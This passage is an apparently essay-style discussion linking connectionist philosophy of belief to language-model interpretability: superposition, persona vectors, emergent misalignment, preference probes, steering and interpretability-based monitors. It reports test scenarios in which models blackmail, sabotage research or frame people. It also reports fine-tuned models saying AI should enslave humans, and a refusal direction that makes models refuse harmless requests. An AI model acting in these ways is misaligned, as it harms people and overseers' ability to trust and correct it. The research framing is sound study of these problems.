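5. So if these networks give the best account of human memory, there are no beliefs or desires as people ordinarily understand them. They would be like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

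One example is a layered network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, for a total of 73 weights and biases. It was trained by backpropagation on ten true propositions, such as "dogs have fur", and six false ones, such as "fish have legs". It also correctly classified two propositions it had never seen, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained another network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the new fact, whereas adding a fact to a database leaves the other entries unchanged. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but the researchers could find no feature that their weights shared as a result.

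Ramsey and colleagues argue only that if the brain works like this, beliefs and desires don't exist, and they take no position on whether it does. Their argument also applies only to networks offered as a theory of thinking, not of the machinery underneath. Hinton and colleagues recommend distributed representations as a way of building schemes such as semantic networks, which give each fact its own labelled links. They write that this gives the schemes some powerful new properties, and that it would be wrong to see distributed representations as an alternative to them. The conclusion that beliefs and desires don't exist is therefore a later reading of PDP.

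### What the critics replied

One reply is that different propositions produce distinct patterns of activity, even though they are stored in the same weights. When the input is "dogs have fur", the four hidden units take on the pattern 21, 75, 73 and 12, and other propositions produce other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people have beliefs even when they aren't using them. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has only one pattern at a time. The network does have a lasting tendency to produce the right pattern when asked, but they argue that nobody can separate this tendency from all the others in the same weights. Their answer matters more for a lasting value like honesty than for a goal that someone is pursuing now, since the goal's pattern could be active throughout.

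Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejects the inference that beliefs can't act as separate causes if a network stores them together. The inference assumes that only a distinct part of a network can cause anything, and Ramsey and colleagues don't argue for that assumption. Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a definite effect on the body even though the molecules that make it up may not form a natural unit in biochemistry.

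Smolensky argued in 1995 that mathematical analysis can find beliefs in the weights of networks like these. A simpler network than his, with no hidden units, shows how analysis can separate what the weights combine. Suppose its weights start at zero and it learns by the delta rule. Every correction adds a multiple of the input pattern to the weights, so the net input for a question q is a sum with one term for each lesson p:

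net = Σ cₚ (xₚ · q)

Here cₚ is the total correction from lesson p, and xₚ · q is the number of units active in both the lesson and the question. In the code that Ramsey and colleagues use, "dogs have legs" and "cats have legs" each activate eight units and share six. The lesson about dogs therefore contributes 6cₚ to the answer about cats, and we can remove that term to see whether the answer changes. But this measures a degree of influence, whereas we ordinarily think a belief can play no part at all in an answer. Every proposition in their code activates the same first two units, so every lesson that changed the weights has some effect on every answer. In a network with hidden units, the contributions also don't simply add up.

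In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel offer a counterexample, a network in which one stored representation can be active while others in the same connections are not. Egan describes it as a very simple distributed network in which they can add or delete a single representation. A sceptic might still ask whether the parts that act separately are truly distributed.

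The philosopher Andy Clark proposed that a belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it, a test that needs no inner parts. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich objects that people often have another reason that would have been enough. In his example, a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and returned by the morning train. Inspector Clouseau concludes that the butler is lying because he remembers that the train is out of service. But Clouseau also knows that the hotel is closed, so he might have reached the same conclusion without the belief about the train. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that this belief played no part. By then, however, Stich had also come to doubt the original conclusion, because even if common sense is badly wrong about beliefs, there may be no fact about how wrong it must be before we should say that beliefs don't exist.

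Clark, in *Dealing in Futures*, suggests that a belief describes what a whole person can do, and need not match any single part of the brain. We could speak of an AI system's values in the same way. That would let us keep using the word "values", but it wouldn't help a developer find and remove a harmful aim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more practical proposal by Nicholas Shea, who locates meaning in clusters of activity patterns. Two networks with different weights could then share a belief if their patterns formed matching clusters. Ramsey and colleagues had conceded that finding a hidden, separable code would seriously undermine their argument. Researchers who study language models have, in effect, been looking for such a code.

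### More features than units

Many of these researchers think that networks represent a feature, such as a topic or a tone, as a direction in their activity. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed that small networks can learn to store more features than they have units, which is called superposition. Suppose a network has two units and three features. Honesty has the direction (1, 0), caution has (−0.5, 0.87) and flattery has (−0.5, −0.87). The network's state is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature, we multiply the state by the feature's direction, number by number, and add the results.

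| Features present | State | Honesty | Caution | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Honesty and caution | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore negative readings, a single feature is read at full strength, two present together are each read at half strength, and three cancel out. Superposition, like coarse coding, therefore works only if few features are present at once. It also has side effects, because adding 1 in the direction of honesty lowers the reading for caution by 0.5.

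In this example, honesty has its own direction across the two units, which we can add or remove even though neither unit is dedicated to honesty. If language models work like this, Ramsey and colleagues were wrong to infer from shared units and weights that nothing inside a network has a separate causal role. Clouseau's case also becomes easier to resolve, because a researcher can check which direction was active before removing anything. But finding such a direction doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers have to test that by experiment.

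### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, looked for directions that correspond to character traits in two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They started with a short description of each trait (evil, flattery and making things up). A program then wrote pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions that might bring it out. The persona vector is the model's average activity over answers that showed the trait minus its average activity over answers that didn't.

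Adding a trait's vector to the model's activity made that trait stronger. Activity along the vector just before an answer also predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.83. When the researchers trained the models further on various kinds of flawed data, the shift in activity along a trait's vector correlated with the change in that trait at 0.76 to 0.97. Shifts along the other traits' vectors also correlated with that change, at 0.34 to 0.86. We would expect such overlap from distributed coding, but it could also arise because data that encourages one bad trait often encourages others.

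The researchers also found that the vectors could work like a vaccine. When they added the vector for evil while training a model on bad data, the model became less evil than it would have otherwise. The vector already supplied the activity needed to fit the data, so there was less error to push the weights toward evil.

### Emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues describe a model that generalised too broadly from its training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user, then asked it about unrelated subjects. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original model never did. These answers included statements that AI should enslave humans.

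A network might well behave this way if its patterns for sabotaging a user's code and for harming people in general overlap substantially. But in a control experiment, the user asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class, and the resulting model showed no such change. The code was equally flawed in both cases, so the model must have generalized from the assistant's reason for writing it. Distributed coding explains why training on one case affects similar cases, but it didn't predict which similarities would matter.

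Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause inside the model. This tool re-expresses a network's activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. One direction had become much more active in the misaligned models. In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model made its answers less misaligned.

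Training a misaligned model on a few hundred good examples restored its behaviour, even when the examples had nothing to do with the original flaw. This resembles the 1986 result in which words recovered without further practice. But we would also expect the model to recover if most of the harm came from one direction, since retraining would only have to reverse that change. The recovery is therefore not clear evidence that values are spread over the whole network.

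### A direction for preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a general representation of preference in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They gave each model pairs of tasks and let it choose which to do. From these choices they fitted a utility for each of 6,000 tasks, using the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the model's activity as it finished reading the task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

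To test whether Gemma used this direction when choosing between two tasks, the researchers added it to the activity for one task's words and subtracted it from the activity for the other's. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1 per cent with the strongest push against it to about 99 per cent with the strongest push in its favour. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The experiment used 150 pairs of tasks, and the researchers chose which range of strengths to report after seeing the results.

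The researchers also gave Gemma an evil persona. When Gemma was the default assistant, its readings along the preference direction were higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones, by an average of 4.52. Under the evil persona, they were higher for harmful tasks, by 1.15. A probe trained on a separate model that encodes only the content of text gave higher scores to the harmless tasks under both personas. The preference direction therefore seems to track what the current persona favours, not just what the text is about.

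The direction also carried over between personas. The evil persona's preferences had a correlation of −0.15 with the default assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. That correlation is modest, but steering worked much better, moving the chance of choosing a task from about 5 to 95 per cent on average across six personas.

This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about utility. A single direction marks options as better or worse whichever persona is active, which looks like the common scale that a utility maximizer needs. But which tasks score highly on it depends on the persona, as the PDP account of context would suggest. Gilg and colleagues looked for a fixed set of preferences behind all the personas and found no clear sign of one.

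### A value or only a handle

Warming a thermostat's sensor with your hand turns the heating off. The sensor's reading controls what the thermostat does, but it isn't the temperature the thermostat is set to keep. Similarly, a direction could steer a model's behaviour without itself being a value.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two conditions for a direction to control a behaviour reliably. Adding it should produce the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. The second condition matters because adding a direction may push the network into states it never reaches on its own. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction for refusing requests that met both conditions in 13 chat models. But adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. The direction controls the act of refusing, since a model that cared about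 preventing harm would have no reason to refuse harmless requests.

The best direction for reading a feature may also differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose that honesty changes the activity of two units by (1, 2) and formal language changes it by (0, 1). Only honesty affects the first unit, so the reading direction is (1, 0). But adding (1, 0) to the activity adds honesty and subtracts formality twice. To add honesty alone, we have to add (1, 2). The cosine between these two directions is about 0.45, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

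Real models show a similar gap. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions from probes with directions found by subtracting averages, as in persona vectors. The cosines between the two kinds of direction ranged from 0.25 to 0.46, and the probe directions steered only weakly. Researchers could push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along the probe directions for the same amount of side effects, but this didn't make up the difference. At a cosine of 0.35, for instance, pushing 1.4 times as hard along a probe direction should have about half the effect of steering along the difference of averages.

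Some behaviours have no good steering direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares 36 sets of prompts, with 250 pairs in each. Steering worked well when the difference in activity between the two answers to a prompt pointed roughly the same way throughout a set, and worse when the differences were scattered. The differences for a value like fairness might be scattered because fairness calls for different things in different situations, so the lack of a single direction doesn't show that a model lacks the value.

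A direction can also be too general. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) looks for directions that shift how Qwen2.5-7B trades one value off against another. The researchers tested each of ten pairs of values with the directions found for the other nine. In 86 per cent of these 90 tests, the trade-off moved by more than ten points. The values may share much of their coding, or the directions may control something broader, such as how cautious the model is.

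Gilg and colleagues' direction passes more of these tests than most. It predicts choices, shifts when preferences shift, and changes choices when researchers alter it. It therefore probably represents the value the model assigns to an option in its current persona. But whatever determines that value must lie elsewhere, because the same direction favours harmless tasks in one persona and harmful ones in another. In the thermostat example, the direction is closer to the comparison between the room's temperature and the setting than to the setting itself.

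To show that a direction represents a value such as honesty, researchers would need to find that it affects more than how honest the model sounds. Pushing the model's activations along the direction should make it look for ways to correct a false impression, including ways that didn't come up when researchers were finding the direction. Removing the direction should make the model less honest when honesty has drawbacks, without making it worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones. The study of a maze-solving network found a partly similar result for cheese, but cheese, unlike honesty, has a location that researchers can see.

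### Where alignment training carries over

If values generalize through overlapping patterns, the way to teach a value is to train on cases whose patterns overlap with those of the situations that matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested many kinds of training data on older Claude models. Their main tests gave Claude the opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time.

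They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new answers to the same kind of scenario, with the assistant also explaining its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much of this data, the rate fell to about 1 per cent.

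A much smaller set of very different examples worked equally well. In these, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice, so Claude never has to resist temptation itself. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Before training, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19 per cent.

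The model trained on the advice also did better in a broad automated audit than the models trained on scenarios resembling the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training directly on a test can therefore hide misbehavior that persists in other situations.

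Other results suggest that what a model learns is tied to the context in which it learns it. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of chats in which Claude had no tools, whereas the tests gave it tasks with tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats reduced misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the user's request. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both findings fit the inference from the onion example that a network links what it learns to every feature that was active at the time.

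Overlap doesn't explain the advice result so easily. The scenarios modelled on the tests had far more surface overlap with them than the advice did, yet they helped less. A defender of the PDP account could say that the important overlap lies inside the network, where the reasons for refusing to blackmail someone resemble the reasons in the advice. That may be right, but if we infer the overlap from the result, the account can explain any outcome. Researchers could instead measure, before any training, how similar the network's activity on each set of training examples is to its activity on the tests, and see whether that similarity predicts which set works best.

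Kutasov and colleagues have a different explanation. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, the model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, where an AI in a dramatic story often behaves badly. As evidence, they report that the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent after they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Their explanation is compatible with distributed coding but doesn't follow from it, since it depends on the text the model was trained on.

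### How far researchers can explain a network

Jack Lindsey, who also worked on persona vectors, is less hopeful about alignment training in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The advice data shows that wider effects are possible, but developers evidently can't yet produce them reliably.

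The update also announces that Anthropic's interpretability team will no longer focus on a complete explanation of neural networks, which has proved difficult to produce. The team now wants to do safety work that can produce results within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools on its products, though the team doesn't consider the monitors reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

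Networks are hard to understand partly because of distributed coding. If each unit helps represent many things, listing what the units do won't explain the network, and overlapping directions are hard to separate. But these models might be too large to explain completely even if every unit had one clear meaning. Hinton and colleagues thought that people who build networks from such units by hand often wrongly believe they understand them, because the behaviour comes from all the units acting together.

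A monitor can work without a complete explanation, but its signal must keep the same meaning. The meaning of Gemma's preference direction changes with the persona, so a monitor trained only on the assistant could misclassify the evil persona's enthusiasm as a good sign.
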